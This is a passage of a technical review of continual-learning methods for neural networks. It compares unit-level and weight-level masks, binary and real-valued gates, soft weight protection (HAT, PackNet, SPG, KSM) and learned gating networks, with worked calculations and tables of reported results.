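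Masana and colleagues report that, on four tasks with AlexNet, their unit-level method has an overhead of 0.2 megabytes and PackNet has 27.3. The PackNet figure equals four bits for each of AlexNet's weights, one per task. PackNet's own encoding would take two bits per weight, or 13.6 megabytes, still nearly 70 times the overhead of the unit-level method. The unit-level masks take only two bits per unit. Most of that method's overhead comes from two real numbers per unit that rescale and shift old features for each new task.

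Real-valued unit gates also take little storage. Wen and colleagues ran 100 tasks on a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters, and the gates for all 100 tasks added 5 million parameters. That is about 0.2 megabytes per task, compared with about 3 megabytes for a binary mask over the weights.

### How fast the weights run out

Suppose each task activates a random half of a layer's input units and a random half of its output units. Each task then uses a quarter of the layer's weights, and two tasks together use on average 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of them, the same share as two random weight masks that each keep a quarter of the weights.

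HAT locks more weights than necessary because it records only whether any earlier task has used each unit. Suppose only task 1 used a particular unit in one layer, and only task 2 used a particular unit in the next. HAT marks both units as used and locks the weight between them, even though neither task uses both units and changing the weight would harm neither task. HAT already stores every task's mask, and those masks could be used to identify which weights earlier tasks need.

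Some methods freeze even more weights. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a rule that freezes every weight into any filter an earlier task has used, whichever unit the weight comes from. The table shows the average percentage of the layer's weights that are frozen after each task if the masks are random.

| Tasks learned | In use by some task | Locked by HAT's rule | Frozen with all used filters |
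|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 56 | 75 |
| 3 | 58 | 77 | 88 |
| 4 | 68 | 88 | 94 |

Learned masks can overlap more than random ones, so real networks may fill up more slowly. *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly AlexNet fills up under HAT and under the paper's own method, SPG. After each task, SPG gives every weight an importance between 0 and 1, based on its gradient, and multiplies later gradients by one minus that importance. Every task in SPG uses the whole network. The figures are the percentages of weights that can no longer change at all.

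| Benchmark | HAT, after the first task | HAT, after the last task | SPG, after the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 15.9 | 99.6 | 5.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 0.2 | 38.6 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | 23.5 | 99.9 | 6.3 |

Konishi and colleagues criticize HAT's unit-level masks, which they say block every weight leading into a used unit. But HAT leaves weights from unused units free to change. The comparison also favors SPG, because it counts a weight with an importance of 0.99 as free even though its gradient shrinks by 99%. SPG protects individual weights rather than whole units, but its protection is also softer, which allows some forgetting. On the CIFAR-100 sequence, SPG's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.9 points, while HAT's did not fall. The TinyImageNet results suggest that the number of units each task opens also matters a great deal.

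### Computation and legibility

If half the units on each side of a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix are closed, a program can copy the open rows and columns into a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, and the layer then needs a quarter of the multiplications. Multiplying the closed units' activities by zero without shrinking the matrix does not reduce the number of multiplications. *Feature Partitioning for Efficient Multi-Task Architectures* (2019), which assigns the channels of an image network to different tasks, describes this pruning as straightforward after training.

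A weight-level mask with a quarter of its gates open leaves the same number of useful multiplications, but they are scattered over the full matrix. Ferré and colleagues explain that standard hardware is built for dense blocks, so scattered zeros don't predictably speed up computation. PackNet's masks therefore save no running time, though they add almost none.

Unit-level masks are also easier to interpret. In *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019) train the network on each new task using units that earlier tasks left inactive. They can then count how many units remain free and how many old ones the new task reuses. From these counts, they found that features in early layers transfer better to new tasks.

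Weight-level masks don't single out the units a task uses. If a mask opens a random 5% of the weights, a unit with 2,048 inputs keeps about 102 of them, so practically every unit takes part in every task. Piggyback's masks show how far a task departs from the backbone in each layer, but usually not which features the task leaves unused.

### Running several tasks at once

A robot might need to perform several tasks on the same image. Mallya and Lazebnik note that PackNet can't do this in a single pass, because a filter's response depends on which of its weights are active. Suppose a unit receives 0.8 from the weights of task 1, and task 2 adds a weight that contributes −1. The unit outputs 0.8 under the first mask and max(0, −0.2) = 0 under the second. The network can't recover the 0.8 from that zero, so it has to run once per mask.

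With whole-filter masks, a single pass can serve every task if new filters never feed into old ones. Mallya and Lazebnik set those connections to zero in a filter-level version of PackNet, so an old filter computes the same value no matter how many filters later tasks add.

Gating units is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. HAT lets later tasks train the weights from new units into old ones, so it must close the new units whenever it runs an old task. Masana and colleagues' method does the same, and they acknowledge that without a task label it needs one pass per task. If connections from new units to old ones are forbidden instead, the new task loses a quarter of a layer's weights when earlier tasks have used half the units on each side of it.

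Gating units makes it easier to process examples from several tasks in one batch. Wen and colleagues do this by giving each example its own gates. Since the gates act on activities, all the examples share one multiplication by the same weight matrix. With weight-level masks, each task would need its own masked copy of the matrix. However, the shared multiplication uses the full matrix, so it doesn't reduce computation by leaving out closed units.

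### PackNet's test with whole filters

The filter-level version of PackNet had room for only one extra task. Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, ranked all filters by an estimate of how much the loss would change without them, and removed 400 per epoch for ten epochs, or 4,000 of the network's 12,416 filters (about 30%). Removing more would have reduced accuracy on ImageNet too much.

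The main problem was the location of the freed filters. The ranking selected 3,730 of the 4,000 from the fully connected layers and only 270 from the convolutional layers, which detect visual features, so filter pruning left almost nothing to retrain in the convolutional layers. In a separate experiment with weight-level pruning, Mallya and Lazebnik found that retraining freed weights in those layers brought the largest improvement on new tasks.

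The table gives error rates in percent after adding a single task.

| Task | Output layer only | Filters, 30% pruned | Weights, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.70 | 29.33 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 35.73 | 24.23 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 34.78 | 16.00 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 13.31 | 8.79 |

Mallya and Lazebnik report 13.97 for cars with weight pruning in this comparison, but that is their figure for a separate network. The 16.00 comes from their test of task order, which used the same set-up.

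On the bird dataset, filter pruning barely beat training a new output layer, and weight pruning did much better. But the two methods also differ in their pruning criterion and the share they remove, and only the filter version forbids connections from new filters to old ones. The result is therefore weak evidence against unit-level masks in general. HAT and the method from Masana and colleagues both fit many more tasks into one network by choosing units differently.

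### Changing the granularity alone

Most comparisons between unit-level and weight-level methods have this problem because they also change how the network trains. Yang, He and colleagues (2020) came closer to isolating the effect of the choice in *KSM*. They trained Piggyback on ResNet-50 with one gate per weight, and again with one gate per kernel, the small block of weights that connects one input channel to one output channel. They repeated the comparison with their own method, KSM, which replaces the zeros in the mask with real-valued scaling factors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

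| Task | Piggyback, per weight | Piggyback, per kernel | KSM, per weight | KSM, per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81.59 | 81.76 | 83.79 | 83.81 |
| Cars | 89.62 | 89.57 | 92.18 | 92.14 |
| Flowers | 94.77 | 94.88 | 96.90 | 96.94 |
| Paintings | 71.33 | 70.30 | 75.0 | 75.25 |
| Sketches | 79.91 | 79.95 | 81.10 | 81.12 |

Using one gate per kernel instead of one per weight made practically no difference, apart from a one-point loss on paintings with Piggyback. However, about half of ResNet-50's convolutional weights are in 1 × 1 kernels, where the two versions are identical. Kernel gates are also much finer than unit gates. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has 589,824 weights, 65,536 kernels and only 512 channels. The experiment shows that Piggyback doesn't need separate gates within a kernel, but it doesn't show whether one gate per channel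 would be enough.

### Neurons or synapses in an associative memory

Podlaski, Agnes and Vogels theoretically compared gates on neurons with gates on synapses (the connections between neurons) in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns of activity and restores a whole pattern from a partial cue. In the classical model, each neuron is either +1 or −1 in a pattern, and storing the pattern adds the product of two neurons' values to the weight between them. Every stored pattern disturbs the recall of the others. In the ungated baseline network of *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2025), recall breaks down abruptly once the number of patterns exceeds about 13% of the number of neurons. The gates in that paper extend recall well past this limit, but they depend on the network's activity, not on a task.

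A simplified calculation shows why gating neurons and gating synapses can have different effects. Suppose there are s contexts with p patterns each, and a pattern changes only the weights that are open in its context. During recall, a neuron with n open inputs gets a push of size n towards its correct value. The other patterns stored in those weights add random noise with a variance of n times their number. If a weight open in one context has a chance q of being open in another, it holds about p[1 + (s − 1)q] patterns, and the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise is

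n / (p[1 + (s − 1)q])

The table assumes 100 contexts and N neurons. The last column shows how many patterns the network can hold at the same signal-to-noise ratio, relative to no gating.

| Gates | Open inputs per active neuron, n | Chance of reuse, q | Relative number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1 | 1 |
| Random 20% of neurons open | 0.2N | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Random 4% of synapses open | 0.04N | 0.04 | 0.8 |
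| Random 20% of synapses open | 0.2N | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The second and third rows open the same number of weights and have the same overlap between contexts. Neuron gates concentrate the open weights on a fifth of the neurons, so each of those neurons receives a strong signal. Random synapse gates spread the open weights over all the neurons, so each receives too weak a signal. In this calculation, randomly gating synapses never works better than using no gates.

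The neuron-gated network stores four times as many patterns as the ungated network, but each pattern covers only a fifth of the neurons. Its total stored information is therefore 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.8 times that of the ungated network, the same as with 4% of the synapses open.

The overlap counts apply directly to trained networks, and the second row has the same overlap as XdG. The capacity figures don't, because gradient descent can find weights that suit several tasks at once, and freezing weights can completely stop later tasks from disturbing earlier ones. The argument against gating synapses also depends on choosing them at random. A learned weight mask, unlike a unit gate, can close the particular weights that disturb the current task and keep the ones that help.

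## Binary or real-valued gates

When the network runs, a gate of 0.3 passes on 30% of a feature, while a binary gate either passes or blocks it. During later training, some methods also use the gate's value to set how far old weights may change, so a value between 0 and 1 protects them only partly. Researchers often conflate these two effects. Sodhani and colleagues, for example, warn that real-valued masks can lead to forgetting and say that only binary masks can rule it out. The warning applies to methods like HAT, where the gate's value sets the protection, but not to real-valued gates in general, because, as they also point out, forgetting comes from updating a weight for several tasks, not from using it for them.

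Methods exist for nearly every combination:

| When the network runs | Old weights fully protected | Old weights partly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Gates select features | PackNet, SupSup, ternary feature masks | XdG with EWC or SI, AdaHAT |
| Gates rescale features | BatchEnsemble, KSM, Piggyback with real-valued masks | HAT with a low s_max, soft subnetworks |
| No gates | – | SPG, EWC |

### Selecting features or rescaling them

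Rescaling a unit with a real-valued gate helps only if no trainable weight can produce the same effect. A unit with activity h, gate g and outgoing weight v contributes v · g · h, the same as an ungated unit with outgoing weight v · g. So a binary gate is enough if v is trainable for the current task.

When weights are frozen, real-valued gates can produce totals that binary gates cannot. Suppose two frozen features contribute 0.8 and −0.5 to a unit, and a new task needs a total of 0.55. Binary gates can produce only 0, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, but real-valued gates of 1 and 0.5 give 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. This limitation matters less when a unit has many separately gated inputs. With 20 inputs there are over a million on/off combinations, and one of them will often come close to the required total. This helps to explain how SupSup's binary weight masks could beat BatchEnsemble's real-valued unit gates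 on 100 ImageNet tasks, although the two methods also used different backbones.

A binary gate takes one bit to store, and a real-valued gate normally takes 32. For the 9,344 units of AlexNet, binary gates take about 1.2 kilobytes per task and real-valued gates take 37, both of which are negligible. For its 54.5 million weights, binary gates take 6.8 megabytes per task, while real-valued gates take 218 megabytes, as much as a separate copy of the network.

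Real-valued gates cause no forgetting if the underlying weights are frozen and each task has its own gates. For example, if a frozen unit computes 2 for an image and task A's gate is 0.3, the unit passes on 0.6. Training on task B then sets a separate gate for the same unit to 0.9. When the network loads task A's gates again, the unit still computes 2 for that image and passes on 0.6. The result would change only if training on task B had altered the weights, a gate that both tasks share, or a shared normalisation layer.

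### How much a soft gate leaks

HAT trains the weights as well as the gates, so it has to protect the weights that earlier tasks use. It multiplies each weight's gradient on later tasks by 1 − a, where a is the smaller of the gate values recorded for the two units the weight connects. If a is 0.9, each update is scaled to 10% of its size, so a hundred later steps change the weight about as much as ten unprotected ones.

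HAT's gate is σ(s · e), a sigmoid that steepens during training, so the share of each update that gets through depends on the final scale s_max and the embedding e. The table gives this share for the case where the two units a weight connects have the same embedding.

| Embedding | s_max = 25 | s_max = 100 | s_max = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 47% | 38% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 38% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.005% | practically none |

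Training on a later task for 100 epochs of 50,000 images, in batches of 64, takes about 78,000 steps. For an embedding of 0.02, the leak over those steps adds up to roughly 26 ordinary steps at a scale of 400 and almost 30,000 at a scale of 25.

But few embeddings are this close to zero. If they kept the normal distribution HAT initializes them from, about 15% of the open gates would leak more than 1% of each update at a scale of 25, and about 1% would at a scale of 400. These estimates fit Serrà and colleagues' finding that a low s_max makes the network forget more, and may also explain why a scale as low as 25 still gave reasonable results.

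Measured forgetting under HAT varies widely. Konishi and colleagues found no forgetting on nine task sequences with AlexNet. Masana and colleagues, also with AlexNet, found that HAT lost 12.7 and 28.5 points on the first two of four flower tasks, but less than 3 points on any bird-species or human-action task. Leaking gates are a plausible cause of the losses on flowers, but Masana and colleagues don't report the gate values.

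Serrà and colleagues regard some leakage as potentially useful, since a partly protected weight can serve a new task at the cost of some forgetting. For a network that keeps learning with limited capacity, they suggest letting the record A of earlier gates fade:

A ← max(a, κA), with κ slightly below 1

With κ = 0.9, a unit that no later task uses starts fully protected, then has a leak of 10% after one more task and 52% after seven. The network would gradually forget its oldest tasks to make room for new ones. The paper offers this only as an idea and reports no results for it.

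### A third state: usable but not changeable

Gates that are exactly 0 or 1 remove the leak, but with a single binary gate per unit, a task can't use a unit without also being able to change it. In the network that Masana and colleagues start from, this is because the gate multiplies both the unit's output and its gradient. Preventing all forgetting therefore requires that no two tasks share an open unit, so a new task can't reuse features learned for earlier ones.

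Their solution, ternary feature masks, gives each unit one of three states for each task:

| State | Contributes to the output | Its weights can change | Which units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | yes | those added for the current task |
| Forward only | yes | not if they connect two old units | those from earlier tasks |
| Masked | no | no | those from later tasks |

The middle state lets a task use an old feature without retraining it. A weight can change if at least one of the two units it connects is new, which is the same as HAT's rule with gates of exactly 0 and 1. The first two states differ only during training and behave identically when the network runs, so the gates in use are still binary.

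One of their diagrams illustrates the gain with two neighbouring layers. The first task uses six units in one layer and two in the other, with 12 connections between them. The second task adds three units to the larger layer and two to the smaller. With separate binary masks, the new units could connect only to each other, through 3 × 2 = 6 connections. With the third state, the second task can use all nine units in the larger layer and all four in the smaller, which gives 36 connections, of which 24 are new and trainable.

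Even two bits per unit are more than necessary, because every task uses all the units that earlier tasks added. A record of which task added each unit would be enough to reconstruct every mask.

Masana and colleagues also let each new task rescale and shift the old features:

x̂ = γx + β

Here x is the feature's value, and γ and β are trainable numbers specific to each task. The factor γ acts as a real-valued gate, so comparing the method with and without this step roughly compares selection with rescaling. The step also adds a shift, β, which a gate doesn't. The table shows mean final accuracy in percent. The first column of results is for a baseline that freezes everything except the output heads after the first task.

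| Benchmark | Tasks | Heads only | HAT | PackNet | Ternary masks | Ternary masks, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 4 | 33.8 | 24.2 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Birds | 4 | 36.6 | 24.4 | 42.1 | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| Human actions | 4 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| TinyImageNet, random classes | 10 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 56.0 |
| TinyImageNet, related classes grouped | 10 | 32.8 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
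| TinyImageNet, larger first task | 10 | 69.9 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 54.0 | – | 59.1 | – | 62.5 |

Rescaling raised the average on all six benchmarks where it was tested, but by at most 1.3 points. In each of the flowers, birds and actions sequences, it improved accuracy on the third task by between 1.6 and 6.9 points but slightly lowered it on the second and fourth. The first task has no older features to rescale. Each new task also trains its own weights from the old features to the new ones, so it can already do much of the rescaling without γ.

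The ternary masks themselves did about as well as PackNet, or better. On ImageNet, much of the advantage may come from how the method allocates its units across tasks. PackNet scored higher on the first three tasks, but its scores then declined as its free weights ran out, and it scored 53.6% on the tenth. The ternary network began with 55% of the weights, added 5% for each later task, and scored 59.9% on the tenth. PackNet might have done better on the later tasks if it had pruned more of the weights it trained on the first task.

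### Partial protection on purpose

SPG, which gates no features and only slows changes to important weights, takes the opposite approach and makes all its protection partial. After training on a task, Konishi and colleagues run the task's data through the network once more and compute the gradient of every weight without changing any. They subtract the average gradient of the layer and divide by its standard deviation to get a score z. The weight's importance is then

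γ = |tanh(z)|

This γ is unrelated to the rescaling factor above. A weight whose gradient is one standard deviation from the layer's average has an importance of 0.76, so later tasks can apply 24% of each update to it. The share falls to 3.6% at two standard deviations and 0.5% at three. SPG keeps only each weight's highest importance so far, so it stores one number per weight however many tasks it learns.

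The tanh function never quite reaches 1, so its computed value is exactly 1 only because of rounding. In single precision, that requires a gradient about nine standard deviations from the average. The small share of weights that SPG blocks completely is therefore largely a consequence of the formula and is little indication of how freely the rest can move.

A weight's importance to an old task can change when the weights around it change, but by then the old data is gone. SPG therefore also runs the current task's data through each old output head, sums the outputs, and computes importance from the gradient of that sum. It also slows learning in the new task's output head by the average importance of the other weights, because the head would otherwise learn so much more easily than the protected layers that those layers would contribute little.

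Konishi and colleagues tested SPG on two groups of task sequences. In five sequences, every task had new classes of photographs. In the other four, the classes stayed the same but the person changed with each task. The network had to tell whether a particular celebrity was smiling, or read a particular person's handwriting. The table gives averages over each group. "Learning" compares accuracy just after learning a task with that of a separate network, and "change" is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since each was learned, both in percentage points.

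| Method | New classes: accuracy (%) | Learning | Change | Same classes: accuracy (%) | Learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.8 | −3.6 | −12.3 | 85.3 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| EWC | 45.1 | −2.5 | −10.9 | 85.2 | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| EWC with SPG's importance | 54.6 | +5.2 | −8.9 | 85.5 | +6.2 | +0.9 |
| HAT | 55.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 82.3 | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Winning SubNetworks | 60.7 | +2.7 | 0.0 | 84.9 | +6.4 | 0.0 |
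| SPG | 61.8 | +7.5 | −4.0 | 87.4 | +7.3 | +1.8 |
| Separate networks | 58.1 | – | – | 78.5 | – | – |

With new classes, SPG forgot a little but more than made up for it by learning new tasks better. Its lead over Winning SubNetworks comes entirely from the 100-task ImageNet sequence, where it scored 58.1% against 51.9%. On the other four sequences, Winning SubNetworks was ahead by 0.2 points on average. SPG forgot less on the longest sequence than on any other, losing 1.2 points. Forgetting can stay low over many tasks because a weight's recorded importance can rise but never fall, so less of each update gets through to important weights with every task.

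When the classes stayed the same across tasks, later training improved SPG's accuracy on old tasks by 1.8 points, a gain that full locking rules out. On these sequences, even a network with no protection against forgetting outperformed HAT and Winning SubNetworks, so their protection hurt performance overall.

SPG, which slows updates, was 7.2 points more accurate on the new-class sequences than a version of EWC that penalises updates using the same importance formula. When Konishi and colleagues gave both methods EWC's importance measure instead, slowing updates was better by 9.3 points. SPG's slower output heads may account for part of both gaps.

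A soft mask only slows a weight's movement, whereas a penalty pulls the weight back towards its old value with a force that grows with distance. A masked weight that receives 5% of each update can still move as far as an unmasked one, given 20 times as many steps. Protection therefore depends on how long the network trains on each new task. Konishi and colleagues used validation data to stop training early, which would have limited the drift.

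#### Soft subnetworks

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *On the Soft-Subnetwork for Few-shot Class Incremental Learning*, use real-valued gates for a different purpose. Their network first learns a base set of classes from plentiful data, then adds new classes from only a few examples each. During base training, their method, SoftNet, learns the weights together with one mask. The mask has a major part, which holds the knowledge to keep, and a minor part, whose gates have values below 1. Kang and colleagues later describe drawing the minor values at random between 0 and 1. To add new classes, SoftNet trains only a few of the minor weights.

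The fractional gates slow learning in those weights. A gate m scales the weight's gradient by m, and when the network runs it scales the resulting change by m again, so the effective weight changes by only m² times the usual amount, or 9% for a gate of 0.3. This makes it harder for the network to fit chance features of a handful of examples, and Kang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on few-shot benchmarks. The sessions share one mask, though, so it isn't conditioned on a task. The fractional gates limit interference between sessions, and the unchanged major weights preserve most of the original knowledge.

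### Training an on/off choice

Besides HAT's steepening sigmoid and Piggyback's straight-through estimator, another way to train binary gates by gradient descent is to open or close each gate at random and train the probability that it is open.

Flipping a coin has no gradient either, but the flip can be split into a trainable number and outside noise. Let log α be the trainable number, and draw u at random between 0 and 1. If the gate opens whenever

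log α + log u − log(1 − u) > 0,

it opens with probability σ(log α). The Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2016, replaces this hard test with a smooth function. For a choice between two options, it is

g = σ([log α + log u − log(1 − u)] / τ)

The temperature τ controls how soft the gate is. When log α = 1, the gate has a 73% chance of opening. With a draw of u = 0.4, the bracket equals 0.59, and the gate is 0.64 at τ = 1 and 0.997 at τ = 0.1. With u = 0.2, the bracket is −0.39, and the gate is 0.40 at τ = 1 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature makes the gates nearly binary but also makes training erratic, because the slope is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few. Designers often start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

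#### The hard-concrete gate

However low the temperature, this gate never reaches exactly 0 or 1. The hard-concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed in 2017, fixes this by stretching the range slightly and cutting off the ends. With their usual settings, τ is 2/3 and the gate is

ĝ = min(1, max(0, 1.2g − 0.1))

Any g below 1/12 becomes exactly 0, and any g above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. When log α is 0, the gate is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest.

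Because the gate can be exactly 0, it has a definite probability of being open at all, and training can put a price on that probability:

penalty = λ · Σⱼ σ(log αⱼ + τ · log 11)

The sum is the expected number of nonzero gates. It is called the L0 penalty after the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries in a list. HAT's penalty instead depends on the gates' values. A network with soft gates could lower such a penalty by halving a gate and doubling the unit's outgoing weights, which would leave its output unchanged and save no capacity. HAT's steep sigmoid makes half-open gates hard to maintain. The L0 penalty avoids the problem because it penalizes the probability that a gate is nonzero.

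At inference, the network drops the noise and computes ĝ from g = σ(log α). The gate is exactly 0 if log α is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 if it is above about 2.4. Between these values it is fractional, so a hard-concrete gate may not end up binary. If HAT used this gate value as a in its rule of scaling gradients by 1 − a, fully open gates would block later weight updates completely, but fractional gates would still let some through.

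#### Soft in training, hard in use

Rounding gates that end training between 0 and 1 can do serious damage, because the outgoing weights were trained with the unrounded values. Suppose ten units each compute 1, have an outgoing weight of 0.5, and end training with a gate of 0.4. Together they contribute 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. Rounding closes all ten gates, and the contribution drops to 0. If the gates had ended at 0.6, rounding would raise the contribution from 3 to 5.

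Methods differ in how they keep a network from depending on half-open gates. Piggyback applies its hard threshold throughout training, so its gates are never half-open. HAT ends every epoch with gates as steep as those it uses at test time. A third approach is to round the gates and then retrain the weights for a while, much as PackNet does after pruning, but this works only if the weights are free to change.

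### Swapping one kind for the other

Few experiments change only the values that gates can take. In *SLE-FNO*, Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026) tried both binary and real-valued gates in Piggyback. They used a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one physical field to another. They trained it to predict the stress that blood exerts on the wall of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) from a series of images showing how a substance spreads through the blood. The first task had 200 simulated cases. Three later tasks, with other artery shapes and flow rates, had only ten each, eight of them for training.

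They found that making the masks binary caused a large drop in accuracy on new tasks, so they kept them real-valued. They don't give the size of the drop. They attribute it to the destruction of fine-grained patterns that the masks had learned during training, which suggests that they trained real-valued masks and then rounded them. If so, the result is an example of the mismatch just described and doesn't show that masks trained as binary would have failed.

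The real-valued masks worked well. In the table, a score of 1 means no error. The last column gives ordinary fine-tuning's score on each task right after learning it.

| Task | Frozen network without a mask | Real-valued masks | Fine-tuning, just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.522 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Third | 0.304 | 0.781 | 0.794 |
| Fourth | 0.513 | 0.832 | 0.864 |

The scores make all the methods look more accurate than they are, since 0.78 corresponds to a typical error of about 40% of the true values. But the masks scored close to fine-tuning and caused no forgetting. After the fourth task, the average score over all four was 0.872 with masks and 0.473 with fine-tuning. Two other methods that leave the backbone frozen averaged 0.875 and 0.876, which is not meaningfully different from the masks given the spread between runs.

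Storage is a more serious objection. The masks contain one real number for each of the network's 2.4 million parameters, so each later task takes as much space as a full copy of the network. Keeping a separate copy fine-tuned on the second task would also have prevented forgetting, and the fine-tuned copy scored slightly higher. By contrast, Elhadidy and colleagues propose a single extra layer for each task, which adds 1.5% to 4.4% to the network.

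For image classification, the closest comparison is between KSM and Piggyback. KSM's real-valued scaling factors beat Piggyback's binary masks by 1.2 to 3.7 points, but Yang and colleagues designed KSM as a separate method, so the scaling factors may not account for the whole gain.

Binary masks also did poorly on Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues' robot-control tasks, which, like the blood-flow problem, require the network to output exact numbers. A classifier only needs to score the correct class above the others, so it can still be right when a feature is somewhat too strong or too weak. The robot-control and blood-flow results are only two cases, but they suggest that the finer control of real-valued gates matters more when the output is a quantity.

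## Gates computed by a network, and tasks without labels

HAT and XdG keep a mask for every task and look it up by the task's label. A trained function can instead compute the gate for each example. If that function takes the image itself as input, the network may not need a label at test time, and similar tasks can end up with similar masks.

A network that computes gates has weights of its own, and later training can overwrite them. Suppose a unit's gate is σ(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ describe the input. Images from task A have x = (1, 1), and training on A leaves v₁ = v₂ = 3, so the gate is σ(6) ≈ 0.998. Images from task B have x = (1, 0), and the unit should be closed for B. Training on B moves v₁ to −6, which gives σ(−6) ≈ 0.002 on B's images. The gate on A's images is now σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, so the unit is nearly closed for task A too, although none of the weights into or out of it have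 changed.

### Learning gates from a task cue

The simplest gating function is a set of connections from the task label to the hidden units. Flesch and colleagues first tested a hand-set version, in which each unit received a weight of +1 from one task's label and −1 from the other's. Ordinary training doesn't find such weights when the tasks come one after the other, because the label never changes while only one task is present, so the network can learn that task without using it.

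To learn the gates, they followed every gradient step with a Hebbian step known as Oja's rule:

Δw = η · y · (x − w · y)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the unit's incoming weights, y is its response and η is the learning rate. The subtracted term stops the weights from growing without limit. Over many steps, the rule turns w towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. With its average subtracted, the cue is (½, −½) in one task and (−½, ½) in the other, so if the cue is the largest source of variation, its two weights end up with opposite signs, as in the hand-set version. The network then learned both tasks in turn and still performed the first at ceiling.

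The demonstration covers only two tasks, and the network still needs the cue. It forgot more when training on each task lasted longer, and the two learning rates had to be carefully balanced. On pictures of trees, the cue was no longer the largest source of variation, and training was unstable until Flesch and colleagues applied Oja's rule to the cue's weights alone. They aimed to model people, who did better on a similar task when they practised one rule at a time, so the work provides little evidence about how the method would scale.

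### LXDG: gates computed from the image

Learned context-dependent gating (LXDG) does not need a task cue. Tilley and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, as in XdG, and gave each hidden layer its own gating network with two layers of 400 units. Each gating network takes the image as input and outputs a gate for each unit in its hidden layer through a sigmoid.

Three extra losses train the gates. Write g(d) for the list of N gates that the current task's inputs d produce in one layer. For an earlier task t, dₜ is a saved sample of its inputs and gₜ is the gating function as it stood when that task ended. The losses are:

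- sparsity: (g(d) · g(d) / N − 0.2)²
- change: (g(dₜ) · g(d) / N)²
- keep: (gₜ(dₜ) · g(dₜ) / N − 0.3)²

With binary gates, the sparsity loss is zero when exactly 20% of the units are open. The change loss grows with the fraction of units that the new task shares with an old one. The keep loss compares the gates that old inputs produce now with those they produced before. Even two identical masks with 20% of their gates open score only 0.2, below the target of 0.3, so the loss keeps pushing the old gates to stay open. Training adds these losses, summed over layers and earlier tasks, to the task loss and an EWC penalty.

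Computing the keep and change losses requires a batch of inputs from every earlier task, but not the correct answers. LXDG works without task labels at test time, but it has to store old data for these losses, which XdG doesn't need to do.

The sparsity loss does not require binary gates. If every gate were 0.447, its square would be 0.2 and the loss would still be zero. The change loss discourages this solution, since gates that are partly open everywhere overlap with every earlier mask, but the first task has no earlier masks to avoid. This may explain why the first task's gates were not binary, while later ones were nearly so. The first task also had the lowest accuracy throughout. Tilley and colleagues suggest a different cause, the random weights at the start of training.

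After 50 permuted MNIST tasks, LXDG with EWC averaged 96% accuracy. EWC alone averaged 72% on the same architecture, and XdG with EWC, which received the task label, averaged 97%. LXDG used stored inputs from old tasks and EWC alone did not, so the 24-point gain comes from the gates and the stored data together.

LXDG had little chance of beating random masks here. If each of 50 tasks opens 20% of the units, the average unit serves ten tasks, and two masks must share at least 3.7% of the layer on average. Random masks share 4%, so learning to separate the tasks can hardly reduce the overlap. The useful result is that LXDG came within a point of XdG even though LXDG did not use the task label.

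In a second experiment, each of the 50 tasks rotated the digits by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and tasks with similar rotations had similar gates. When Tilley and colleagues plotted the masks in two dimensions, they formed a ring ordered by angle. This happened even though the change loss pushes all masks apart, presumably because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar images. LXDG also retained accuracy better than EWC alone. Shared gates could help a new task reuse old features, but the experiment didn't measure how much they helped.

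### Active dendrites

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, protect the gating function by changing only a small part of it at a time. Each hidden unit has several dendritic segments, which are lists of weights u₁, u₂ and so on that read a context vector c. The unit computes

output = (w · x + b) · σ(d)

where d is the response uⱼ · c of the segment that reacts most strongly, whether positively or negatively. Each layer then keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A real-valued gate thus helps to decide which units win, and the winners form a sparse subnetwork. Training updates only the winning units and, within each of them, only the segment that supplied d. Segments that respond to other contexts stay as they were.

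For permuted MNIST, the context vector c is a prototype, the average of all the training images in a task. At test time, the network uses the prototype closest to the image as c. If task boundaries aren't marked during training, the method uses a statistical test to compare each new batch with earlier ones and creates a new prototype when they differ.

With known task boundaries in training, the network averaged 94.6% after 10 tasks and 81.4% after 100. Without them, it averaged 94.3% and 76.9%. Adding SI to the version with known boundaries raised accuracy to 97.2% and 91.6%. XdG, which receives the task label at test time as well as in training, scored 61.4% on 100 tasks without SI and 95.4% with it.

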